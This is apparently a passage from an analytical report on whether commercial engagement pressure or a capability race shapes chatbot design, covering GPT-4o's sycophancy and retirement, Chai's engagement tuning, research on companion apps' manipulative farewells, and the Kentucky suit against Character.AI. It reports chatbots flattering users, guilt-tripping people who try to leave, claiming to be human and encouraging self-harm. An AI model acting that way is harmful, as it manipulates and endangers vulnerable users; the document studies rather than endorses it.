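In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting signs of mental illness, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

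Many users hated the change. They found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o the day GPT-5 arrived. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the reaction the largest user backlash in the company's history. Altman told reporters at the dinner that OpenAI had "definitely screwed some things up". The company had assumed nearly everyone would welcome an upgrade and had not considered how attached some people were to GPT-4o. He thought only a very small percentage of users had such relationships.

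OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying subscribers. Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). He added that the company would watch how many people used the model before deciding how long to keep it.

The launch and the reversal are conflicting evidence about whether OpenAI was maximizing engagement. A company trying to do that would be unlikely to replace its most loved model overnight with a less warm one. If Altman's explanation is honest, OpenAI expected people to value ability over manner, as a company absorbed in a capability race might. It was partly right, since developers writing software evidently didn't miss GPT-4o's warmth. Altman said that revenue from the company's API, the interface through which developers build on its models, roughly doubled in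 the first 48 hours after GPT-5 came out.

The reversal is harder to explain as a result of the race. Serving an older, less capable model takes computing power and does not advance the frontier. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because customers wanted it, and offered it to those who paid. By then the company also knew far more about the model than it had in April, including that people in fragile states had come to harm while using it.

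The decision to restore GPT-4o wasn't necessarily cynical. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) says that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that others preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Some people had also come to rely on the model for support, and removing it without notice could have hurt the vulnerable users OpenAI wanted to protect. Adults may also reasonably want a choice of models. But a company that brings back a model for any of these reasons is responding to its customers, and most race models don't include customers.

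In September, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects. The campaign to keep GPT-4o treated this as a deception. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, publicly defended the switching as a safety measure and that OpenAI continued it despite the protests. The switching annoyed some of OpenAI's most devoted paying customers at the moments when they were most attached to the product. Engagement tuning doesn't easily explain that, but fear of further harm and bad publicity could.

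### Code Orange

In October, Turley sent employees an urgent message declaring a "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to the memo described earlier, which set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

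If the employees described the message accurately, this is the clearest evidence for the commercial explanation. Turley was responding to competition, as a company in a race would, but he identified the problem as a lack of connection with users. The memo set a target for the number of users, which OpenAI could reach without making its models more capable.

ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to 800 million by the autumn, or about 8% a month if growth was steady. The memo's goal of 5% more daily users between October and the end of the year works out to only about 2% a month. These rates are only roughly comparable, because one is for weekly users and the other for daily users, and the 5% may have come on top of growth that OpenAI already expected. But if growth was slowing, the memo fits the prediction that companies will work harder to keep existing users once new ones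 become scarce.

The message is weaker evidence that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter users again, because a company can also win daily users with faster answers or better search, and the reporting mentions only one of the memo's goals. OpenAI was also tightening its rules that month. It updated GPT-5 on 3 October to recognize distress better, and on 27 October it added a section to its rules for model behaviour that discouraged language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. But Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again.

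OpenAI then made ChatGPT warmer. In November it announced a new default model in *GPT‑5.1* (2025), saying users had told it that AI should be "enjoyable to talk to" as well as smart. In his "code red" memo in December, Altman called for "better use of user signals", the kind of training data that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from its effect on engagement.

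OpenAI's release notes show that it made the default model more conversational in January 2026, then more measured and grounded in February. In March, it cut back on "teaser-style phrasing" at the end of answers, giving "You'll never believe…" as an example. Such teasers encourage users to keep chatting, so a company that wanted only longer conversations would have kept them. OpenAI seems more likely to have wanted a tone that would bring people back without irritating or harming them, which is roughly how Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe its aim.

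### Retirement

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business customers could keep using it in their own customized chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The company said it was retiring the model because it had built improvements inspired by GPT-4o's warmth into newer models, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

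People inside the company gave the Wall Street Journal another reason for retiring the model. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, officials said in internal meetings that they had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. The two reasons are compatible, but OpenAI gave only the one unrelated to harm in its public notice.

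GPT-4o was more popular among people who could use it than the 0.1% figure suggests. According to a February petition, free users couldn't select the model, and ChatGPT kept switching subscribers to GPT-5 unless they changed it back. If one user in twenty had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% is about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report hundreds of millions of daily users, which would make the number several times larger.

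Even so, OpenAI had little to lose by retiring GPT-4o. If 500,000 people had each been paying $20 a month and all had cancelled, the company, valued at $500 billion, would have lost $120 million a year. Most would probably not have cancelled. OpenAI would also have saved the cost of running an old model and reduced its exposure to further lawsuits like the 13 that a California judge had just consolidated. It retired the model when it was worth least to the company and had become a legal risk, so the decision isn't the kind of costly, voluntary sacrifice that would count strongly against the capital-accumulation account.

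The users who remained were unusually attached. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts about the first attempt to withdraw GPT-4o, in August 2025. According to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, more than a third treated the model as more than a tool, and over a fifth called it a companion. People who post in a campaign to save a chatbot are not typical of its users, so these shares can't be generalized to ChatGPT's users as a whole. But they suggest that the loudest complainers were not mainly missing a capability.

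By 11 October 2026, a petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures, 量子位 reports, and supporters had begun asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others could run it. OpenAI had scheduled the oldest API version for withdrawal on 23 October. Digital Matters, a website about web design and marketing, gives 14 January 2027 as the date of GPT-4o's complete removal from the API in *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

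OpenAI continued its safety work after retiring GPT-4o, and in September 2026 it published a test of how models handle conversations about mental health, developed with more than 80 licensed experts. More persuasive evidence comes from outside the company. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, simulated over 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies, released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, though they sometimes still struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce insights into real conversations, but Transluce ran the evaluation itself.

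ChatGPT kept growing during this period. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion weekly users, twice as many as when the company withdrew HH. OpenAI evidently didn't need GPT-4o's level of flattery to grow. It might have grown faster with more flattery, but nobody outside the company can check.

### What each side has to concede

The race to build more capable models doesn't fully explain OpenAI's decisions, because the company repeatedly spent effort on being liked. It kept a training method that reportedly did little for reasoning, brought back an older model because subscribers missed it, and responded to competitive pressure by setting a target for daily users. Popularity may well pay for OpenAI's research, since the company needs billions of dollars for chips and data centres. If so, OpenAI could stay in the race only by turning investment into a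 product people kept using, which is most of what the commercial explanation claims.

Nobody has produced a document or a witness showing that OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to flatter people, so those who favour the commercial explanation cannot claim that it did. Enrique Cortés-Rello, an AI specialist interviewed in Expansión's *¿La IA te dice lo que quieres oír* (2026), likewise says there is no evidence that companies designed their models specifically to keep people hooked. He attributes the flattery to training data written by people who like to please. That explanation is incomplete for GPT-4o, because OpenAI also trained the model on users' choices and, by its employees' account, favoured a version that brought people back more often. The published evidence is consistent with a company that rewarded approval and return visits, had no adequate test for how those rewards were changing the model's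 behaviour, and acted when the results became public.

If return visits had governed every decision, OpenAI would not have made GPT-5, a cooler model, the default, or kept routing emotional conversations away from GPT-4o while its users complained. Pressure from the press and the courts can explain some of this. But the first wrongful-death suit over GPT-4o came in August 2025, the same month as GPT-5, so OpenAI must have done most of the work of making the new model less sycophantic before the suit.

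The judgement of each decision depends on how much OpenAI knew at the time. In April 2025 it could say that it had misread its own tests. When it restored GPT-4o in August and returned to user signals in December, it knew what relying heavily on those signals could do. Altman bet that the company could keep the warmth and the extra use without the sycophancy. Transluce's results give that bet some support, at least for people in obvious crisis, but they don't show whether someone who is merely lonely, or proud of a bad idea, now gets a more honest answer.

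## Companion apps and the design of attachment

Replika, Character.AI and Chai sell chatbots as companions, while OpenAI sells a general assistant that some people came to treat as a friend. If companies tune chatbots for engagement because they need growing revenue, the tuning should be easiest to find in companion apps, whose customers come for a relationship. The public evidence on these apps is also better in some ways than the evidence on ChatGPT, because Chai published its experiments on keeping users and outside researchers have tested how several apps respond when a user tries to leave.

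### How companion apps make money and keep users

Companion apps earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. In the Harvard Business School working paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) observe that many of these apps have sessions as long as those of games but lose a lot of users in the long run. Companies with such apps have to keep finding new users or get better at keeping the ones they have.

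Character.AI lets people talk to characters, including celebrities, fictional figures and romantic partners. It had more than 100 million characters by August 2025, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against the company. Users made many of them. The app is free, but $9.99 a month buys extra features, including characters with better memory. Memory makes conversations less repetitive, but it also makes a companion harder to replace, because a rival's chatbot has no record of the user's past year.

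Replika gives each user a single companion and has charged for intimacy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when it began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety or suicidal feelings. De Freitas and colleagues report that when it removed erotic role-play, users described something like grief. Such attachment gives the company some power to raise prices, but it also means a routine change to the product can hurt its customers badly.

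An app can also try to win back someone who has stopped using it. The Independent's *Mom sues Character.AI after 11-year-old son found sexting with ‘Whitney Houston’* describes a lawsuit in which a mother alleges that when her son took a break, Character.AI's chatbots made an "aggressive effort to regain his attention". She has not proved this in court.

Figures for how long people spend on these apps vary widely. In 2023 Character.AI claimed that its users averaged two hours a day, according to The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025), and critics such as Miller still use that number. More recent figures suggest much less. The Independent reports that the app had about 20 million monthly users in December 2025, and the Kentucky complaint cites an August 2025 press report that users spent more than 2 billion minutes a month chatting. Together, these figures work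 out to about 100 minutes a month per user, or just over three minutes a day.

Both figures could be roughly right if the two-hour average covers only people who open the app on a given day, or only the most devoted users. At two hours a day, about 560,000 people would account for all 2 billion minutes. Either way, the typical person who tries Character.AI is probably not absorbed in it, and the worry about attachment mostly concerns a minority.

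### Choosing the replies that keep people talking

Chai Research, which runs the Chai app, described its engagement tuning in unusual detail in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with GPT-J, a freely available language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and trained it further on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland.

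The researchers then trained a second, much smaller model on Chai's records, which included 50 million partial conversations, to predict how users would react to a reply. In the simplest version, a reply counted as a success if the user sent another message. Another version counted a reply as a failure if the user pressed a button to get a different one. Chai therefore didn't have to pay anyone to rate replies or ask its users what they thought.

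In the live app, GPT-J wrote four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. GPT-J itself did not change. A small improvement in each reply can add up, because the user can stop after any reply. If the chance that the user continues after each reply rises from 90% to 92%, the average conversation lengthens from 10 exchanges to 12.5.

Irvine and colleagues assigned new users to one of three versions of the scoring model, or to a chatbot without one, and followed them for 30 days. The table compares each version with the chatbot that had no scoring model.

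| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best version would have raised that to about 13%. The advantage grew over the month, which suggests it wasn't due only to the novelty of a livelier chatbot. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points each, so the order of the top two versions is uncertain.

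The version that lengthened conversations most did least for retention. The version that avoided replies users rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it appears to have brought back about twice as many extra users. This complicates the idea of a company hooking its users, because someone who returns when the chatbot gives fewer bad replies may simply be getting a better product.

Even so, this counts as engagement tuning, because GPT-J became no more capable. Irvine and colleagues say engagement was their goal. They assume that people talk longer and come back more often when they find a chatbot captivating, and they did not measure whether users became happier, lonelier or more tired. The paper is an unfinished preprint, written mostly by the company's own staff, with the placeholder X in place of several numbers.

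The experiments also suggest why a company like Chai would spend money on engagement and leave the most capable models to others. Using ten times as much data to train the scoring model raised the gain in conversation length by 11.4 percentage points, while making the scoring model ten times larger raised it by only 5. A one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper about the same platform, advertises a "cheaper, better alternative" to trillion-parameter models in its full title and compares chatbots by the average time each visiting user spends with them.

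### When a user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the app a chance to respond. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and the rate exceeded half among some of the longest conversations.

The researchers tested how six of the most popular companion apps respond to a goodbye, collecting 200 replies from each. The language model GPT-4o played the user, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells". It exchanged four messages with the companion before the researchers' script sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people then judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye.

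Of PolyBuzz's replies, 59% were judged manipulative, as were 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The average for these five apps is 37.4%. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none, and including it would lower the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, followed by implying that the companion would suffer.

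The researchers conclude that some platforms actively exploit farewells, but they recorded only what the companions wrote and had no access to the decisions behind it. On three of the apps, they picked popular characters at random, and a character may object to a goodbye because its author wrote him as a jealous boyfriend. A model trained on romantic fiction might do the same without anyone at the company having thought about farewells. Chai had trained a model specifically to keep conversations going, yet it had the lowest rate of such replies among the five apps, although its chatbots had probably changed by the time of the test.

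Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider a public purpose as well as profit, and it was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. Replika is the closest comparison because it also offers a single supportive companion, but it sells subscriptions. The gap between Replika's 31% and Flourish's zero fits the commercial explanation. However, this comparison covers only two apps, and a wellness coach has less reason than a would-be partner to plead with someone who is leaving.

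De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app, ending in one of these lines, and rated how much they would want to stop using the app. The last column of the table comes from this second experiment, which used a slightly curter neutral line.

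| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| It demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| It asks if the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| It begs the user not to go | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

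All five lines kept people longer than the neutral one did. The line in which the companion had "one more thing" to say kept them longest, and it didn't make people in the second experiment any more likely to want to quit. The needy and coercive lines kept people for less time than that one and put them off the app. Participants were also more likely to think a company using those two lines deserved to be sued.

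A company that ran these experiments on its own users would therefore drop the lines that sound most sinister and keep the one that arouses curiosity. That choice wouldn't necessarily benefit users. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity line made participants more curious about what the companion would say, but did not make them expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more. It worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need an established bond.

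Message counts can overstate how much people want to keep talking. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative line and found that about three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many replied only to be polite. An engagement dashboard would record someone who was trying to leave as a more active user.

These experiments don't show that manipulative farewells make money. The most effective message kept people chatting about 80 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye, and nobody checked whether they came back the next day. Subscriptions depend on people coming back, and Chai's results suggest that longer conversations are a poor predictor of whether they will. The participants were also paid and new to the companion. Someone attached to it after months of use might find its pleas to stay harder to resist, or might be used to them.

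### Relief from loneliness and the cost of heavy use

The same companions can also help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In one of the studies, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. A lonely person who opens an app every evening because it makes the evening easier is using it for its stated purpose, so high retention among such people is partly a sign that the app works.

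The commercial implications depend on how long the relief lasts. If a companion helped people make friends, it would lose customers, as a dating app does when couples form. If it comforted them only while they were talking to it, they would have to keep coming back. Muldoon and Parke assume something like the second case when they argue that apps profit by prolonging loneliness. A week is too short to tell which case is correct.

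*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked.

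Loneliness fell slightly on average, but people also spent slightly less time socializing. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused either change. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for initial differences.

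Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. Something else may also have caused both. For example, a woman whose partner moves out in the second week might become lonelier, see fewer friends and spend more time talking to ChatGPT. The break-up would have caused all three, and adjusting for how she felt on the first day wouldn't reveal it. Heavy use might still have made things worse for some people, or stopped them from getting worse. Researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random to separate these possibilities.

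The trial assigned versions at random, and people given the expressive voice used it the most, averaging 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If engagement itself were harmful, this group should have done worse. Earlier accounts of the trial say that the version made no difference. The paper reports that among people who spent the same amount of time, those with the expressive voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text, though the advantage faded with heavier use. This comparison is less reliable because the version affected how long people talked. Someone who spent ten minutes a day on text may have been needier than someone who spent the same time on the more engaging voice.

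The results may not carry over to companion apps. Nearly three-quarters of the participants had never used one, they averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, and researchers had recruited them rather than studying people who sought out a companion themselves. Conversations on personal subjects, the trial's closest equivalent to companion use, left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended conversations did. So there is reason to worry about the heaviest users and evidence of short-term relief from loneliness, but not yet of how using Replika for a year affects people.

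### What Kentucky alleges about Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its two founders in January 2026 and filed an unredacted version of the complaint in October. The state has not yet proved any of its allegations.

The central claim about engagement in the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint is that the company designed its characters to attract children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". The complaint says the company creates characters to match demand and holiday marketing so that people will visit the app and stay on it. It also claims that the app encourages emotional bonds without effective safeguards and deliberately deceives users into thinking a chatbot is a real person. The app carries disclaimers, but the complaint says chatbots contradict them by claiming to be human.

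The unredacted version adds examples from 2025. NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*, a syndicated news report, describes one chatbot that insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and told them to starve themselves, and another that encouraged someone who was thinking about self-harm. The state says at least some of the people involved were children, but the circumstances of the conversations are unclear.

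Character.AI did not immediately respond to the October filing. In January it said, "We will continue to defend our technology and our commitment to user safety," according to the Kentucky radio station WKMS (2026). It had already restricted open-ended chats for minors in November 2025, and it has introduced tools for users in crisis. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour and couldn't. His test is weak evidence about 2025 because the app had changed by the time he ran it. The state says children can get round the new restriction by giving a false date of birth.

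If the state proved that all these conversations took place as described, they would be strong evidence that Character.AI's safeguards had failed, but little evidence of engagement tuning. A chatbot that insults people doesn't obviously make them want to return, and a company trying to maximize retention would have good reason to fix it. The hostile replies fit better with an app that was released before its makers could control it.

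The complaint also alleges that the founders put rapid growth and future profits ahead of safety and launched the app in September 2022 before finishing the safety work they had endorsed that February. It quotes one of them, Noam Shazeer, saying in a 2023 interview, "let's just like build this thing and launch as fast as we can". This resembles the behavior of developers in race models, who skimp on safety to save time, but the complaint describes a race to dominate the market for AI companions. Google had declined to release LaMDA, a conversational model the founders had helped to build. Character.AI got ahead by releasing something similar, whether or not its model was better.

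The dates are wrong in part of the state's account of what the founders knew. It says they left Google after a controversy in June 2022, when a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA was sentient. The Dispatch says they left in November 2021, and the complaint itself says they founded the company that year. They could still have known about the controversy by the time they launched.

The allegations about attachment are closer to engagement tuning, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. The state infers the company's intent from the app's features, users' reviews and an outside risk assessment. Many adults choose Character.AI because they want characters that stay in role, so a convincing character does not by itself prove that the company intended to exploit anyone. Internal experiments like Chai's would be much better evidence, particularly if they showed that the company had kept a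 version it knew was bad for children because children used it more.

### Are companion companies in the race?

Companion companies compete hard for users, and Chai at least did so with GPT-J, a small, freely available model. This fits the commercial explanation well, but a race for capability doesn't easily explain why Chai would put so much work into choosing among GPT-J's replies when other companies already had far more powerful models.

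A defender of the race explanation can reply that this proves very little, since nobody claims that every company with a chatbot is racing to build the most capable AI. If Chai and Replika are outside that race, their behaviour can't show what drives the companies in it.

The objection is right about the limits of these cases, but a company outside the race is still a useful comparison. Chai shows that the need to keep users can by itself lead a company to tune its product for engagement. So when a frontier company, one building the most capable models, does something similar, the race is not the only possible explanation. To find out whether the same commercial pressure is at work there, we need evidence from the frontier companies.

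In 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders to work on generative AI. The Dispatch calls the deal a $2.7 billion acquisition, but NDTV describes it as a licence, and Character.AI still operates its app. To take in $2.7 billion at $9.99 a month, Character.AI would have to sell 22.5 million year-long subscriptions, more than it has monthly users.

Google seems to have paid for Character.AI's engineers and technology, since it did not buy the companion app. This favours the explanation that Google was racing other AI developers, because it could have tried to buy the app too if it had mainly wanted Character.AI's devoted users. But it may have left the app out for legal reasons, given that it had already declined to release LaMDA. A spokesman says Google played no part in developing Character.AI's products.

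The deal also suggests that Character.AI was always partly in the capability race. It built its own language model, ran it on Google's chips, and employed people whom a frontier company wanted back. Its investors could hope to profit from subscribers or from a larger company that needed its staff. A companion app company can therefore make money from its position in the race. This broadly fits the capital-accumulation account, although the money here came from a competitor's demand for talent, not from users' attachment.

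Frontier companies' own companion features are a more direct test. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to the makers of Chai and Replika and to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok (Louisiana Attorney General, *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states in demanding companies end predatory AI*). They said internal documents showed Meta had approved AI assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). The Louisiana Attorney General says the documents covered children as young as eight.

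Flirting with users doesn't make a model more capable, so the capability race doesn't easily explain why Meta would allow it, except as carelessness. A company that makes money from people's attention has a clearer reason to allow it. But permission for these conversations isn't proof that Meta designed them to keep people on the app. The passage about romantic role-play concerns only Meta, and it would be unfair to accuse xAI or Anthropic of the same thing just because they received the letter.

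OpenAI's case is more revealing because its position changed. Around 2020, when Replika was running on OpenAI's technology, OpenAI staff debated companionship and emotional manipulation, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some thought the arrangement was too risky, while others thought adults should be free to choose. The companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. By autumn 2025, it was letting customers choose a "friendly" personality for ChatGPT and planning to allow erotic conversations for adults.

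Between those two decisions, OpenAI gained investors who expected a return and hundreds of millions of users. The plan became public in the same month as Turley's message about competitive pressure. This is some evidence that frontier companies will move towards what companion apps sell as they come to depend on consumers. Alternatively, the staff who wanted to treat users as adults may have eventually won the argument, or OpenAI may have become more confident in its safeguards. The company said it would ask a council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' wellbeing.

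Restraint would also threaten OpenAI's business less than Replika's. If Replika made its companion less absorbing, it would have little else to offer its customers. OpenAI could still sell help with code, homework and office work to people who don't want a companion.

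## Revenue sources and the capability race

If the need for revenue shapes how companies design chatbots, companies with different sources of revenue should design them differently. The race models don't predict this difference because they don't distinguish between kinds of customer.

### What an extra message is worth

A social network can show someone another video for almost nothing, but a chatbot company pays for computing every time its model answers. More use helps the company only if each extra answer brings in more than it costs.

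Suppose each answer costs 1 cent to produce. A light user sends 10 messages a day (300 a month), and a heavy user sends 100 (3,000 a month). With advertising, 26% of answers include an ad, and each ad earns 5 cents. A subscriber pays $20 a month, and a pay-per-use customer pays 2 cents per answer. All these numbers except the 26% are invented for the example.

| How the company earns money | Monthly profit from a light user | Monthly profit from a heavy user |
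|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $0.90 | $9 |
| Flat subscription | $17 | −$10 |
| Payment by use | $3 | $30 |

The heavy subscriber costs $30 a month to serve and pays $20, so the company loses $10 every month he stays. If flattery led the light subscriber to talk ten times as much, it would turn a $17 profit into a $10 loss. A gym has a similar problem, because it earns most from members who keep paying and rarely come. A chatbot company can limit messages or sell heavy users a more expensive plan. But under a flat price, it should want a chatbot that people are glad to have but don't use heavily.

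The 26% figure is the web analytics firm Similarweb's estimate of the share of ChatGPT responses that carry an ad, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. At that rate, if an answer costs a cent, each ad has to earn about 3.8 cents to pay for the answers around it. Actual ads may earn much less. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is at most about $1 per user per year, enough to pay for 100 answers at a cent each. People who see ads bring in more than this average, because it includes subscribers to ad-free plans and people in countries where OpenAI hadn't yet launched ads. Even so, OpenAI may have been losing money on long free conversations unless its answers cost far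 less than a cent.

Advertising on ChatGPT also depends on what people talk about. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, a model looks for signs in the conversation that the user might buy something and writes a search query. If someone asks about a trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand, the query might be for hiking shoes. The system finds matching ads, scores them, and holds an auction among the best. Often it shows no ad, which OpenAI's engineers consider a normal and successful result. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or other outcomes, so an ad that people ignore usually earns OpenAI little.

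Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to want people to use ChatGPT habitually, but less reason to prolong any particular conversation. If someone talks to ChatGPT about a bereavement until three in the morning, OpenAI probably earns nothing from ads that night, particularly as it barred ads near sensitive subjects such as mental health when it began testing them. But the same person may ask about hiking shoes next week, and if personalization is on, the system can also use non-sensitive information from earlier conversations to choose ads.

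Charging by use rewards extra use most directly, and Anthropic depends on it most. In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic calls this its "pay-for-intelligence" model and expects it to supply the "substantial majority" of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that for every $100 a group of customers spent on Claude a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even counting those who left. If extra use were all that mattered, Anthropic would have a stronger reason than almost any other company to tune its models for engagement.

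However, most customers who pay by use are businesses, and they have a reason to check what they are getting. A bank that pays for every answer doesn't want flattery, and if the model approves faulty code, the bank's engineers have to fix it. Large buyers can run their own tests before choosing a supplier. They also have bargaining power, since Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

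Business customers won't always guard against flattery. A programmer who enjoys praise for his code may ask his employer to keep buying the tool that provides it. Some business customers also make money from engagement. If a companion app company pays its AI supplier based on usage, it pays more the longer users talk, so the supplier can profit from users' attachment without designing anything to encourage it.

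### Advertising or subscriptions?

Many companies with both a free and a paid service have to decide how heavily to advertise to people who might later subscribe. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models this decision for AI search products such as ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews.

Each time someone without a subscription sends a query, the company chooses whether to include an ad in the answer. The person then uses the answer or goes elsewhere, perhaps to a rival. Each ad-free answer people use adds to their good experience of the product, which makes them more likely to stay, and they subscribe once they have built up enough of it. Answers with ads add to their exposure to advertising, which makes them more likely to leave for good. In each period, a subscriber is worth the subscription price minus the cost of computing.

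Both kinds of free answer cost the same to produce, so the company compares only the money it can make now with the money it can make later. It shows the ad when

$$R \times P \ge \beta\,(F_{\text{free}} - F_{\text{ad}}).$$

Here $R$ is what the ad earns if the person uses the answer, and $P$ is the probability that they do. $F_{\text{free}}$ and $F_{\text{ad}}$ are the expected future profits from that person after an ad-free answer and after one with an ad, and $\beta$ discounts money that arrives later.

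For example, say an ad earns 4 cents when people use the answer, and half of them do, so it brings in 2 cents on average. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and costs $9 a month to serve is worth $220 if the company discounts each month's profit by 5%. If leaving out the ad raises the chance that this person subscribes by 1 in 5,000, leaving it out is worth about 4 cents, so the company should do that. If the ad earned 10 cents instead, it would bring in 5 cents on average, and the company should show it.

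Zhang and colleagues find that stronger outside competition makes ad-free answers more attractive. When people can easily switch, fewer of them use answers with ads, and free users become harder to keep. In the main version of the model, subscribers don't leave for rivals, so the company has more reason to turn free users into subscribers. In simulations with 500 users over 20 periods, a company that always showed ads earned more at first but lost users and gained fewer subscribers. Dropping the ads later didn't fully make up for having shown them.

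This is a useful reply to the view that competition must make companies treat users worse, but it relies on some strong assumptions. The proof requires a condition on how the long-term advantage of ad-free answers changes as rivals improve, so part of the result is assumed. The model also covers only one company's decisions, so rivals never respond by changing their own ads or prices. Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about how ads affect subscriptions. Seeing ads makes people more likely to subscribe in the main model, as if they were paying to escape the ads, but less likely in an extension that is supposed to include the main model as a special case.

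The result also concerns the number of ads rather than engagement tuning. Any ad-free answer that people use counts as good experience, whether it helped them or only pleased them. Zhang and colleagues don't consider flattery. If it made people feel they had a better experience, a company in their model would gain subscribers from it, so competition could increase flattery while reducing ads.

### OpenAI's ads and Anthropic's refusal

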